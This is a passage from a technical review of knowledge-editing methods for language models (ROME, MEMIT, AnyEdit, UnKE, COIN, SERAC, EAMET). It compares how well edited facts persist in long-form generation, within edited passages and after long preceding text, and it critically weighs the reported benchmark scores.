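*Better Call SAUL* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2024) still used both scores, applying them to GPT-J after 10,000 simultaneous edits. Here the entropy score did expose severe repetition. Fine-tuning with extra paraphrases and unrelated facts scored 86.6 on the standard short tests, but entropy fell from 622 to 209. One edit had moved a railway line from Melbourne to Singapore, and when asked about the line's surroundings, the model wrote "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne". SAUL, the paper's method, trains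 the model on the new fact followed by an unrelated true sentence, so that it also learns to continue the text after the answer. Entropy recovered to 601, and the short-test score was 87.7. However, a fluent paragraph that drifted back to Melbourne would also score well on entropy.

### How the articles go wrong

Rosati and colleagues read 200 CounterFact articles, the 20 lowest-rated for each of five editors on each of two models, GPT-J and Llama 2 chat. They describe the types of error but did not count how often each occurred.

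Some articles revert to the original fact almost at once. A model edited with MEMIT credited the iPod to Nintendo, then wrote in the next sentence that Apple had developed it. Other articles misspell the subject's name. In one about the actor Alain Delon, "Delon" became "Deloy" and then "Deloyg". A misspelled name also produces a different key, which could further weaken a weight edit.

An article can also drift from its subject to another entity. After an edit placed Milan in Japan, one article called the city Japan's capital, then described the government of Tokyo and never returned to Milan. A GPT-J article about the Marathon Oil Tower became one about an "Empire Building". GPT-J's articles also drifted without editing, with a topicality score of 5.4, about the same as after a MEMIT edit. Editing is a more likely cause of drift in Llama 2 chat, whose unedited articles scored 7.0.

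In another case, the model kept the new fact but described a different person. After an edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the model wrote about a cosplayer of the same name, born in Russia in 1985. In the related article, Guimard was still a friend of the French author Benoîte Groult. Edits can also spread to facts they should not change. After an edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the model also described her teacher, Denis d'Inès, as Polish.

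Prompt edits failed in their own way, because the model could reject the new fact. The researchers told GPT-4 that the Econlockhatchee, a river in Florida, flows into the Wadbilliga. In one article, GPT-4 rejected the claim because the Wadbilliga is in Australia, and in the other it presented the claim as a recent clarification. The researchers had already reworded the prompt to reduce such refusals.

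Even the articles listed as good edits contain serious errors. In one, the philosopher Martin Buber is born in Dhaka and founds Merton College, Oxford, in 1952, although the college dates from the 13th century.

### What LEME cannot show

LEME is a weak test of whether edited models revert to the original facts, because Llama 2 chat had learned them in only 18% of the CounterFact edits, and GPT-J in 8%. Edit consistency was slightly lower when the model had learned the original fact.

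The human raters also agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.30 at first and 0.35 after the researchers replaced the poorest surveys. By question, it was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for factual consistency, 0.09 for topicality and −0.02 for internal consistency. The edit consistency scores are therefore usable, but the claim labels, with agreement of about 0.65, are better evidence of factual drift than the ratings. The high internal consistency scores (6.3 for MEMIT's main articles) mean very little, which is unfortunate because an article that contradicts itself about the edited fact is the most direct sign of a reversion.

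The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-3.5, used as a grader without training, also showed heavy drift on Llama 2 chat, where scores for other facts fell from 5.7 to 3.3 with ROME and 2.8 with MEMIT. But it gave IKE 2.6 for the new fact, while the trained grader gave it 4.7.

Each article gets only one score per question, which is the biggest gap for measuring persistence. An article that first places the tower in Rome and later in Paris may score the same as one that starts by placing it in Paris. The articles are only about a paragraph long, and the model is prompted for the edited property, so it often states the fact near the start. A better test would find every mention of the tower's location and plot the share that give "Rome" against position in the text. The annotators highlighted 1,985 sentences as evidence for their labels, which might be enough for a rough version of this test,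 but the published results aren't broken down by position.

The models are also old. Apart from GPT-4, which was tested only with prompt edits, the newest dates from 2023. False facts such as CounterFact's may make the task artificially hard, because they conflict with much of a model's other knowledge. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, found that for 10% of CounterFact edits, the subject and the old answer appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on false facts that contradicted such well-documented pairs, it answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. They propose using invented but plausible events from 2030 to 2035 instead. These avoid the conflict, but most have no old answer for a model to revert to, so they can't be used to test for reversion.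 Their tests also use questions with short answers.

### Rewriting Wikipedia and using facts in longer tasks

Few later studies look at long output. Pohl and colleagues let models write freely but stopped them after 20 tokens. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) and *ManiEdit* (2026) use "long-form" differently, for tests that compare the output with a long passage that was itself the edit.

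Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of document-length output in *DocMEdit*. They compared the November 2023 and November 2024 versions of Wikipedia article introductions and kept 37,990 that had gained at least one new name. The edit supplies the new facts, an average of 2.8 per article. The model then receives the old introduction and has to update it without changing anything else.

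Weight edits did badly on a score that measures how well the rewritten text includes the names in each new fact. Llama 2 scored 0.5 without an edit, 2.5 with MEMIT, 7.2 with fine-tuning, 12.2 with IKE and 23.9 with SKEME, which looks up relevant facts in a knowledge graph and adds them to the prompt. Human readers also judged the text less coherent after weight edits.

The results by length are closer to a persistence curve than anything in LEME. On Llama 2, both prompt methods improved the shortest documents (up to 512 units of combined input and output), while fine-tuning and MEMIT made them worse than no edit. From 512 to 1,024, only the prompt methods helped. Above 1,024, almost every method failed. Length may not be the only cause, because longer documents also differ in subject and may contain more new facts. The number of facts has its own effect, since fine-tuning beat the prompt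 methods when there were five or more. The prompt also includes the old introduction, so a model can fail simply by copying it.

Zeng and colleagues sorted the errors in 100 outputs for each combination of model and method. Unsupported additions made up 78.4% of the errors and ignored updates 8.6%. As in LEME, damage to the rest of the text was a bigger problem than missing new facts, at least among the outputs with errors.

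DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, did much better, scoring between 45.5 and 55.9 with the new facts in its prompt. It scored 27.2 before any edit, perhaps because it had seen some of the updates in training. The paper states that editing harmed unrelated content in all models, but its figures for DeepSeek-V3 don't support this. The score for names that should have stayed the same was 88.8 without an edit and between 88.6 and 92.4 with one. The researchers didn't test weight edits on DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear whether those would also work better in a stronger model.

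Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model uses an edited fact when the task doesn't ask for it. They edited Llama 3.3 70B to change the usual baking temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. Another model judged whether each result fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

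Across 24 false facts, a persuasive system prompt usually carried the fact into the finished work, except when the fact was blatantly false. Synthetic document fine-tuning did too. This method trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, in which the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to split a description several paragraphs long into single-sentence edits. Still, training on varied documents teaches the model to use the fact in the middle of long text, and locate-then-edit methods include no such training. The judge gave one verdict per response, so these results don't show whether the fact held throughout.

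Memory-based editors can avoid the problem by turning their edits into prompt edits. The editor in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) detects in an early layer that an edit applies, stops the computation, and restarts with the stored fact added to the prompt. The fact then stays available for the whole answer, whereas GRACE applies its correction at a single token. The paper reports that sampled outputs kept the new fact throughout.

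### Reasoning and repeated edits

Reasoning models write a long text before every answer, and weight edits often fail in that text. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edited models could produce the right next token and still use outdated knowledge while reasoning. Some invented explanations to make their reasoning coherent. *CRANE* (2026) found similar failures in reasoning models that also take images. It uses a language model to read the whole chain of reasoning, which the standard scores don't cover.

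Graders have also become stricter about retractions. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a language model rates complete answers to two-step questions from 0 to 5. An answer that gets the first step right and then drifts off topic gets 3. The example of an answer scoring 0 states the edited fact, takes it back and continues with the old one. LEME's scale has no rule for retractions, so its graders had to decide how much a late one should count.

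Rosati and colleagues made one edit at a time, so their results don't show what many edits would do to long text. Two later papers give examples. In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), a model edited repeatedly with MEMIT could only repeat words, while one edited with AlphaEdit wrote fairly fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the edited fact. *LyapLock* (2025) made 10,000 edits in a row to Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. With the older editors, the text often lacked the new answer and filled up with repeated words or meaningless characters. Both papers chose these examples to show the advantages of a new editor and give no failure rates for them, but AlphaEdit's output shows that text can stay readable after many edits even when the new fact is missing from it.

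## Edits whose content is a long passage

When the edit is a paragraph rather than a single answer, the model has to learn many facts at once, and how well it learns each one depends on how far into the paragraph the fact appears. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task as "unstructured knowledge editing", along with UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 passages containing false facts. One passage describes Maurice Le Boucher, an organist who has played for over 20 years, has performed in churches and concert halls, and now works at St. Mary's Church in his hometown. The edit pairs the passage with a question about his profession and why he is so sought-after. The benchmark also includes a reworded version of that question and several sub-questions about single facts, such as where he works.

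### One changed state for a whole passage

ROME and MEMIT attach a fact to the last token of its subject, but a passage may have no single subject. When Deng and colleagues attached short edits to the last token of the question instead, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%.

Their own method, UnKE, still uses the question's last token, because the state there can draw on the whole question, but it changes far more weights. It first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state at that token, around the seventh layer, that will make the model write the entire passage. It then retrains all of that layer's weights, including the attention weights, until the layer produces this state from the question. The training also penalizes changes to the states at the question's other tokens and in ordinary text.

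The whole passage then depends on one vector at one position. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AnyEdit* that a change to one token's state loses influence over later output. They cut passages to different lengths and edited them into Llama 3 8B with MEMIT. They also used causal tracing, the noise test behind ROME, to measure how much disturbing the input changed the probability of the target text. Both edit success and this effect shrank as the target grew longer. They describe targets beyond about 100 tokens as the problem, but in another of their tests MEMIT and AlphaEdit already did much worse beyond 30 tokens.

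The tracing result is weaker evidence than it looks. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length whatever the edit does. If every token has a probability of 99%, a passage of 100 tokens has a probability of 37%. Noise can't lower a probability much if it is already near zero. If Jiang and colleagues measured the probability of the whole target, part of the decline they found is due to the target's length alone.

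Tian, He and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *AnyEdit++*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on long examples and calculated how sensitive the last token's final state was to each earlier state. Sensitivity fell by orders of magnitude beyond a distance of a few tokens. However, this calculation holds the text fixed. When a model writes freely, a change at the question alters the first words, which influence the words after them.

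After editing with UnKE, answers to the original question in UnKEBench scored 93.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order (100 is a perfect match). Changing a single state can therefore be enough to reproduce a passage almost exactly, at least at the lengths in this benchmark. The changed state does lose influence over distance, but this loss does not set the fixed limit that Jiang and colleagues call an "efficacy barrier".

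### Editing chunk by chunk

AnyEdit changes the hidden state at several points along the passage, so that each change has to control only a short stretch of text. It works as follows:

1. Split the passage into chunks Y₁, Y₂ and so on, by default 40 tokens long for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen 2.5.
2. Give the model the question X and all the chunks before Yₖ, and take the hidden state hₖ at the last token of this input.
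3. Use gradient descent to find the change δₖ that makes the next chunk most likely, which means maximizing log P(Yₖ | X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁) with hₖ replaced by hₖ + δₖ.
4. After the last chunk, update the weights so that they produce all the changed states.

For a 100-token passage, Llama 3 gets one change at the end of the question and one each at the passage's 40th and 80th tokens. The last step can use MEMIT, AlphaEdit or UnKE to update the weights. With MEMIT, the extra work raised the average editing time on UnKEBench from 16 to 21 seconds.

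The table gives Jiang and colleagues' ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3 8B on UnKEBench.

| Editor | Original question | Reworded question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 20.7 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 37.9 |
| AnyEdit with MEMIT | 93.0 | 85.9 | 41.7 |
| AnyEdit with UnKE | 99.7 | 85.8 | 41.5 |

Chunking makes a huge difference to MEMIT but only a small one to UnKE. The sub-question scores are much lower, partly because ROUGE-L penalizes a correct short answer inside a longer sentence. The method itself may also lower them, because the change at the 80th token responds to a state that the model computed after reading the question and 80 tokens of the passage. If someone asks only where Le Boucher works, the model has not read that text and may never reach a similar state.

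### Length and position in the output

Errors also build up as the model writes out the passage. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted UnKEBench into four groups by length. AnyEdit's scores fell as the passages got longer, and its errors increased toward the later tokens, especially in long passages. The scores of their own editor, also called DynEdit, fell more slowly. In the longest group it led by 23.9 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts matching runs of words.

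One likely cause is that AnyEdit fits each change with the exact earlier text in place, while in use the model continues from its own output. If the model gets a name wrong in the second chunk, its state at the start of the third doesn't quite match the one the edit was fitted to, so the next correction is weaker. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the model changed the title of a cartoonist's series from *The Adventures of Captain Comet* to *The Adventures of Captain Cosmos*. It also got the next title wrong, and the rest of its answer no longer followed the passage.

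Position is only one factor in whether an edit succeeds. Another AnyEdit answer gave the artist Danie Mellor's birthplace as Kuala Lumpur instead of Chertsey in its first sentence. Fu and colleagues found that tokens were harder to edit when the unedited model was less certain what came next, and that these tokens were more often names, nouns and verbs than function words. DynEdit therefore works through uncertain stretches in smaller steps and gives uncertain tokens more weight in training. An error in a name may barely lower an overlap score, because these scores treat every word alike. A 60-word passage with one wrong city can still score about 98 on ROUGE-L.

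DynEdit's advantage depends on whose AnyEdit results one uses. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, Fu and colleagues report BLEU scores of 91.6 for DynEdit and about 78 for AnyEdit on the original questions, but Jiang and colleagues had reported 88.9 for AnyEdit on the same benchmark. On reworded questions, Jiang and colleagues' score for AnyEdit (81.4) is slightly higher than Fu and colleagues' score for DynEdit (80.3). The evidence that errors increase along the passage is more convincing than the evidence for the size of the improvement. Sub-questions also remained difficult, and DynEdit's best ROUGE-L score on them was 46.9.

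AnyEdit++ changes where the chunks begin. Fixed windows can cut through a phrase or an equation, so Tian and colleagues start chunks at the tokens the model finds most surprising, with about one chunk per 40 tokens. They argue that this reduces interference between the changes, since all of them go into the same weights. If chunk t has key kₜ and change δₜ, the model receives this total at the start of chunk j:

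Σₜ δₜ (kₜᵀAkⱼ),

where A is a matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text and of the edit itself. Only the term with t = j is wanted. The others grow when the keys are similar, and neighboring fixed windows tend to have similar keys.

Tian and colleagues tested AnyEdit++ on EditEverything, Jiang and colleagues' collection of texts that include mathematics, code, news and poetry, with entries of up to 458 tokens. AnyEdit++ raised the average BLEU score from 72.6 to 75.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.3 to 50.1 on Llama 2 7B. Tian and colleagues then edited Qwen 2.5 7B with 300 worked solutions to mathematics problems, most longer than anything in EditEverything, and AnyEdit++ beat AnyEdit at every length.

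The fine-tuning method FT-UKE did far better than either of them on EditEverything, averaging BLEU scores of 99.9 on Llama 3.1 and 99.5 on Qwen 2.5. A model's weights can therefore hold a text of several hundred tokens almost word for word, so the trouble with long targets comes mainly from how locate-then-edit methods write to the weights.

### Asking for a fact from the middle

Most people would ask about one fact from a passage rather than have the model recite it, and the fact's position in the passage matters even though the answer is short. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, tested this on 975 passages from AKEW, a benchmark that turns short edits such as CounterFact's into paragraphs. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each passage by next-token prediction, which is also how models acquire most of their knowledge.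 They compared ordinary fine-tuning of one feed-forward block with LoRA and AdaLoRA, an extension of LoRA. The models then had to complete sentences and answer questions about facts taken from the passage in order.

Recall was much worse for later facts. Between the first fact and those after the sixth, ROUGE scores dropped by up to 56% and a semantic similarity score by up to 38.3%. The decline appeared with all three training methods, both models and both kinds of question, and again on UnKEBench. Zhou and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found steeper declines in the larger models.

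Part of this decline could come from the facts themselves. A passage tends to open with something the model may already know or can guess, such as a person's profession, and to close with vague praise that is hard to match word for word. One passage, for example, begins by correctly calling Marek Edelman "a Polish-Jewish political and social activist". Subtracting the unedited model's score at each position would remove this difference, but the reported declines don't include that correction.

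The next experiment avoids the problem by testing the same facts in two ways. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer to the bare question, then measured it again after adding the text that came before the fact in the passage, making sure this text did not contain the answer. On the bare question, the probability fell sharply for later facts, but it almost fully recovered when the earlier text was added. The model had stored the later facts but could use them reliably only when the earlier sentences were present. They call this "context reliance".

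The recovery may not depend on the exact wording, because the earlier sentences also give information about the subject that might help any model guess. Testing the same text on an unedited model, or a different text about the same person on the edited one, would separate these explanations.

### Why training ties a fact to the text before it

Next-token training teaches a model to predict each fact from all the text before it. If a passage opens with Lionel Messi's date of birth and later states that he won the 2022 World Cup, training makes "World Cup" more likely when all of that text precedes it. The training doesn't distinguish his name, which is relevant to the prediction, from his irrelevant date of birth.

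Zhou and colleagues prove that this can happen in a much simplified transformer. Two earlier tokens receive nearly all the attention. One of them, p, is relevant to the answer, and the other, q, just happens to be there. Let δ be the attention on q divided by the attention on p. Before training, p points to an old answer with strength r. One training step of size η then raises the new answer. Because the step acts on the mixture of p and q, each token gets only part of the new association. The resulting scores are:

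| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| p and q both present | η | r / √(1 + δ²) |
| Only p present | η / √(1 + δ²) | r |

Suppose both tokens get equal attention (δ = 1), r = 0.71 and η = 0.8. When both tokens are present, the new answer outscores the old one, 0.80 to 0.50. When q is missing, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, so the model reverts to the old answer.

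Zhou and colleagues describe context reliance as "an inherent consequence of gradient-based optimization", but their proof supports a weaker claim, because they chose r and η so that the reversion occurs. In the same example, the model would give the new answer in both cases if η were above 1, which suggests that stronger training might solve the problem. However, when they trained Llama 3 for 10, 20 and 30 steps, recall still fell with position every time. The proof gives a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that the problem is widespread comes from the experiments.

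Two obvious remedies also failed. Training on one sentence at a time slightly improved recall of later facts but hurt recall of early ones, and recall still declined through the passage. Zhou and colleagues blame lost connections between sentences, such as a "he" with no name to refer to. The result is also some evidence against their explanation that the model comes to depend on earlier sentences. It can't have learned to do so if it never saw them alongside the later ones during training, so something else must make later facts harder to recall. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered recall at every position and did not stop the decline.

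### Training on short contexts

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction whether it sees all the preceding text or only the last few tokens. The window is five tokens long for chat models and ten for base models. The training minimizes

L = L_next + α · KL(P_full ‖ P_short) + β · L_keep.

L_next is the usual next-token loss. The KL term measures how much the prediction from the short window differs from the prediction with the full text. L_keep penalizes weight changes that would affect ordinary text.

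ROUGE scores fell by 41.8% from the first facts to the last with fine-tuning, and by 22.9% with COIN. The next table shows ROUGE-L scores for the chat version of Llama 3 8B on questions about single facts. "AlphaEdit, split" means AlphaEdit applied to the passage's facts one by one.

| Editor | AKEW, completing a sentence | AKEW, answering a question | UnKEBench sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
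| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit, split | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 23.6% is the relative increase from 36.0 to 44.5 in the last column. (Its introduction gives 25.6%, which matches the gain in precision, one component of the score.) On the base version of Llama 3, the corresponding gain was only 3.8%. The KL term doesn't account for all of the improvement, since fine-tuning with only L_keep added reached 40.7 on UnKEBench.

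AnyEdit and UnKE did about as well as no edit at all. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the test, since earlier work scored how well models recited whole passages. But Jiang and colleagues also used UnKEBench's sub-questions and reported a score of 41.7 for AnyEdit, while Zhou and colleagues reported 13.6. Different prompts or scoring may explain the discrepancy. Both sets of results still show a large gap between reciting a passage and answering questions about it.

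COIN's short window could also introduce errors about people the edit doesn't mention. One passage states that the biologist Kalevi Kull spent his early childhood in a place called Florentia. The last few tokens before "Florentia" are roughly "spent his early childhood in", which could describe anyone. Training the model to predict "Florentia" from those words alone might make it say that other people grew up there too. Zhou and colleagues checked for general damage with GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, but GLUE would not reveal this kind of error.

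### When earlier text helps

Earlier text helped recall in these experiments, while unrelated text before a question can weaken an edit. The two findings are compatible because an edit works best when the model's internal state resembles its state when the edit was made. For a ROME edit, several pages of unrelated text move the model away from that state. When a model is trained on a passage, however, it learns a fact in the sixth sentence with five sentences before it. Restoring those sentences before the question therefore brings the model closer to its state during training than asking the question alone.

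If this account is right, placing an unrelated report before a question about Le Boucher's church should not help recall and may make it worse. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, because they restored only the original text.

A model sometimes generates part of the missing text itself. Asked when Kull was born, the fine-tuned Llama 3 began with "According to his birth certificate", a phrase from the passage, and then repeated itself without giving the date. COIN's answer was "On 16 May 1952."

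The retention ratio is also harder to interpret for edits of this kind, because it is based on the assumption that a question with no added text is the easiest case. For a fact deep in an edited passage, the right added text can raise the success rate and push the ratio above 1. A study of long inputs should therefore report whether the added text comes from the edited passage.

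## Questions asked after long passages and inside long documents

Many weight edits fail when just a few hundred words about the edited subject come before the question. Adding unrelated text before those words does little further harm to weight edits, but it badly hurts SERAC, which keeps its edits in a separate list.

### A passage about the subject

Ma and colleagues edited 2,000 facts from CounterFact into Llama 2 7B chat, one at a time, and put roughly 300 words before each question. One edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The model reads the opening of the dictionary's Wikipedia article, with the word "Persian" deleted, and then completes "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". A longer version first adds an article about the Philippine president Manuel Roxas. Other versions replace the article with a scripted dialogue of three to five turns,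 or insert part of a hotel-booking conversation into that dialogue.

An edit succeeds if the new answer appears in the first sentence of the output. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeed on direct questions, with the percentage of outputs containing the old answer in brackets.

| Text before the question | MEMIT | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
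| Passage about the subject | 81.2 (14.5) | 55.7 (26.3) | 70.9 (9.8) | 93.2 (8.2) |
| Unrelated passage, then passage about the subject | 79.9 (12.0) | 51.7 (20.8) | 42.2 (13.9) | 98.3 (5.0) |
| Dialogue about the subject | 81.6 (9.7) | 56.7 (20.0) | 69.8 (9.5) | 93.6 (7.4) |
| The same dialogue with an unrelated exchange inserted | 80.5 (8.3) | 58.1 (18.0) | 48.8 (11.2) | 93.4 (6.7) |

After the passage about the subject, the retention ratio is 0.56 for ROME, 0.81 for MEMIT and 0.71 for SERAC. Adding the unrelated passage, which is about as long, lowers ROME by only 4 points and MEMIT by 1.3, but SERAC by almost 29. Turning the passage into a dialogue makes almost no difference, although these dialogues are scripted, unlike the live chats Ma and colleagues also held with edited models.

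Related text can revive the old answer. Even with the word "Persian" deleted, the passage still hints at it by mentioning Tehran University Press. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around such clues, using lead-in sentences of up to 20 words.

Ma and colleagues did not run an unedited model on these long inputs, but one editor they tested, Knowledge Neurons (KN), can serve as a rough substitute. KN, which alters individual neurons, produced the new answer to only 2.3% of direct questions. It gave the old answer to 32.8% of reworded questions, close to the unedited model's 31.8% on direct ones. That rate rose to 50.8% after the passage about the subject and 50.2% after the unrelated passage.

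The passage made the old answer more likely, and a further 300 words changed almost nothing, so ROME's losses are unlikely to come from a general difficulty with inputs of this length. But the experiment has no condition with an unrelated passage alone, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the passage's subject matter and how much from having any text there.

The losses are larger on zsRE. ROME falls from 95.9% to 20.9% after the related passage, and MEMIT falls from 92.5% to 40.3%. After the unrelated passage, they score 20.1% and 33.5%, so extra length lowers MEMIT's score more here than on CounterFact. In most of these failures, the model gives neither the new answer nor the old one. After a dialogue, ROME gives the new answer in 15.1% of cases, the old one in 0.8%, and something else in about 84%.

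Using a larger model did not prevent the drop in scores. On Llama 2 13B with CounterFact, ROME scored 53.9% after the related passage and 58.7% with the unrelated one added, while MEMIT scored 55.9% and 55.4%. Edits that reflected real changes between 2021 and 2023 were more durable. GPT-J edited with either method answered every direct question correctly without added text. After a related passage, it still scored 84.4% with ROME and 80.2% with MEMIT.

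### Why SERAC loses so much

Ma and colleagues attribute SERAC's losses mainly to its gate, the classifier that decides whether an edit applies. The reversion rates suggest that the gate is only part of the problem.

When the gate misses a question, the original Llama 2 answers it, and the KN results suggest that it would give the old answer about half the time. With the unrelated passage in front, SERAC's outputs contained the old answer in 13.9% of cases, so the gate may have missed about 28% of the questions. But 58% of the answers failed. The other 30 percentage points probably came from questions that the gate caught but SERAC's second model, which has only 160 million weights, answered wrongly.

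The same calculation for the related passage alone gives about 19% missed questions and 10% wrong answers from the small second model. Most of the additional loss may therefore come from that model's trouble with longer text. The estimate is crude because the questions that the gate misses may not be typical, but the zsRE results also suggest this explanation. On zsRE, the unrelated passage cuts SERAC's success from 78.0% to 20.5%, and its reversions to old answers also fall, from 6.3% to 2.5%. If the only change were that the gate missed more questions, reversions should have risen.

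Better gates alone might then recover less than Ma and colleagues expect. They suggest that SERAC could match IKE if its classifier were perfect.

### Where the prompt edit sits

The rise in IKE's score from 93.2% to 98.3% with the unrelated passage is probably noise or a copying error. The same 98.3% appears for fill-in-the-blank questions after the related passage, although scores for such questions are 75% to 79% with the other three kinds of text. On zsRE, the unrelated passage lowers IKE's score from 93.9% to 73.5%.

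Ma and colleagues don't state whether IKE's new fact comes before or after the passage. If they treated the passage and the question together as the prompt, the fact probably comes first, and 300 to 600 words separate it from the question. If the fact follows the passage, the gap is close to zero however long the input is. The scores show that IKE usually works with long inputs, but not how far back the model can use a stated fact.

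### When the question uses a pronoun

Weight edits do much worse when the question replaces the subject's name with a pronoun, as in "The language of it is". After the related passage, ROME's success rate falls from 55.7% with the name to 21.3% with the pronoun, and it gives the old answer more often (34.9%) than the new one. MEMIT's success rate falls from 81.2% to 39.6%.

Both methods tie their correction to the subject's name, so when the question uses only "it", they depend on the name appearing earlier in the passage.

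FT-M, which fine-tunes only on the answer's tokens, handles both questions better. In a separate test on 1,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 100% without added text, 90.6% after the related passage and 85.7% with a pronoun. The pronoun may matter so little because FT-M doesn't tie the fact to one token. But Ma and colleagues report no scores for unrelated questions in this test, and a model that tended to answer "Russian" to almost any question would also score well.

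### Editing with longer text in place

ROME computes its key by averaging over very short texts, so an obvious remedy is to use longer ones. Ma and colleagues also averaged over related passages, unrelated passages and dialogues, each cut to 100 tokens. ROME's success rate rose from 55.6% to 71.8% after a related passage and from 21.0% to 29.0% on questions with a pronoun.

This supports the idea that longer inputs move the key away from the one the edit was fitted to. But the gain may be overstated. If the added text included the opening of the Wikipedia article that later came before the question, the method had already been given part of the test text.

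Another remedy changes the input rather than the edit. The edited model first extracts the question from the long text, then answers with that question repeated at the end of the text. Success after the related passage rose to 62.1%, or to 74.0% when GLM-4, a different language model, extracted the question. When the question used a pronoun, the scores were 45.2% and 67.0%, respectively. The passage remains in the input, which may explain why even restating the question cleanly doesn't bring ROME back to 99.9%.

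In their work on WISE, Wang and colleagues tested how much adding text during editing helps. They put ten random ten-token sequences before every question while making the edit. Without these sequences, success after 1,000 edits fell from 0.77 to about 0.62 on the edited questions and from 0.72 to about 0.55 on reworded ones.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the sequences help the model handle varied contexts, but they don't describe any tests that put text before the question. The result shows that varied text during editing helps with ordinary questions, but its effect on questions asked after a long passage remains unknown.

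### Unrelated text of up to 200 tokens

Even a few unrelated words can weaken an edit when many edits share the same weights. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make 200 CounterFact edits at once, then added text before each question. The unedited model wrote this text from openings such as "The", "However" and "Never". One example is "To make a cake, you", followed by a sentence about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux.

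They ran the test twice, with different length ranges. A response counts as a success only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. The table gives MEMIT's success rates in percent.

| Tokens before the question | LLaMA2-7B, first test | DeepSeek-7B, first test | LLaMA2-7B, second test | DeepSeek-7B, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.50 | 99.50 | – | – |
| 5 | 84.15 | 90.35 | 84.75 | 94.20 |
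| 10 | 80.35 | 84.25 | – | – |
| 50 | 77.40 | 85.10 | – | – |
| 200 | – | – | 66.50 | 82.25 |

As the added text grows from 5 to 200 tokens, MEMIT keeps 78% of its success on LLaMA2 and 87% on DeepSeek. Those figures exclude the loss caused by the first five tokens. Compared with no added text, MEMIT keeps about 68% and 83% of its success at 200 tokens. These last two figures are approximate because they combine two tests whose results for DeepSeek differ by almost 4 points at the same length.

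The first five tokens lowered LLaMA2's score by about 14 points, and the next 195 lowered it by about 18 more. Unrelated text can therefore do serious harm by itself, so clues to the old answer are less likely to have caused all the damage in Ma and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose, however, because they made only one edit at a time.

### How EAMET aligns the edits

Dai and colleagues explain the losses by the way MEMIT combines edits. Each edited fact j has a key kⱼ and a correction rⱼ, the change that would produce the new answer. For an input with key k, the edited layer adds

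Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ, where wⱼ = kⱼᵀM⁻¹k.

The matrix M summarises the keys of all the edited facts and of ordinary text. Ideally, a question about the Eiffel Tower gives a weight of 1 to the tower's correction and 0 to the others. Text before the question changes k, which changes the weights. The layer might then add 80% of the correction toward Rome and 15% of another landmark's correction toward Tokyo.

EAMET tries to make this mixing less harmful. It first computes all the keys and measures how similar each pair is. It then finds the corrections one at a time by gradient descent, adding two penalties to the usual goal of making the new answer likely. One penalty compares the overall pattern of similarities among the corrections with that among the keys. The other requires a close match for the 50 most similar keys. Facts with similar keys then get similar corrections, so mixing a little of one correction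 into another does less damage.

Adding 200 tokens of text lowered EAMET's success by at most 7% on the three models tested. EAMET takes only slightly more computing time than MEMIT. With one or ten edits, the two methods performed about equally well on questions without the added text, so EAMET mainly helps with large batches of edits.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Dai and colleagues used MEMIT to edit facts in LLaMA2 and compared the ten facts whose keys and corrections matched best with the ten that matched worst. After five tokens of text, the success rate was 94% for the best-matched facts and 46% for the worst-matched. After 50 tokens, the rates were 90% and 45%. The mismatch predicts which facts fail once any text is present, but the badly matched facts got hardly any worse as the text grew. It therefore explains why edits fail after added text better than it explains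 why they fail more often after longer text.

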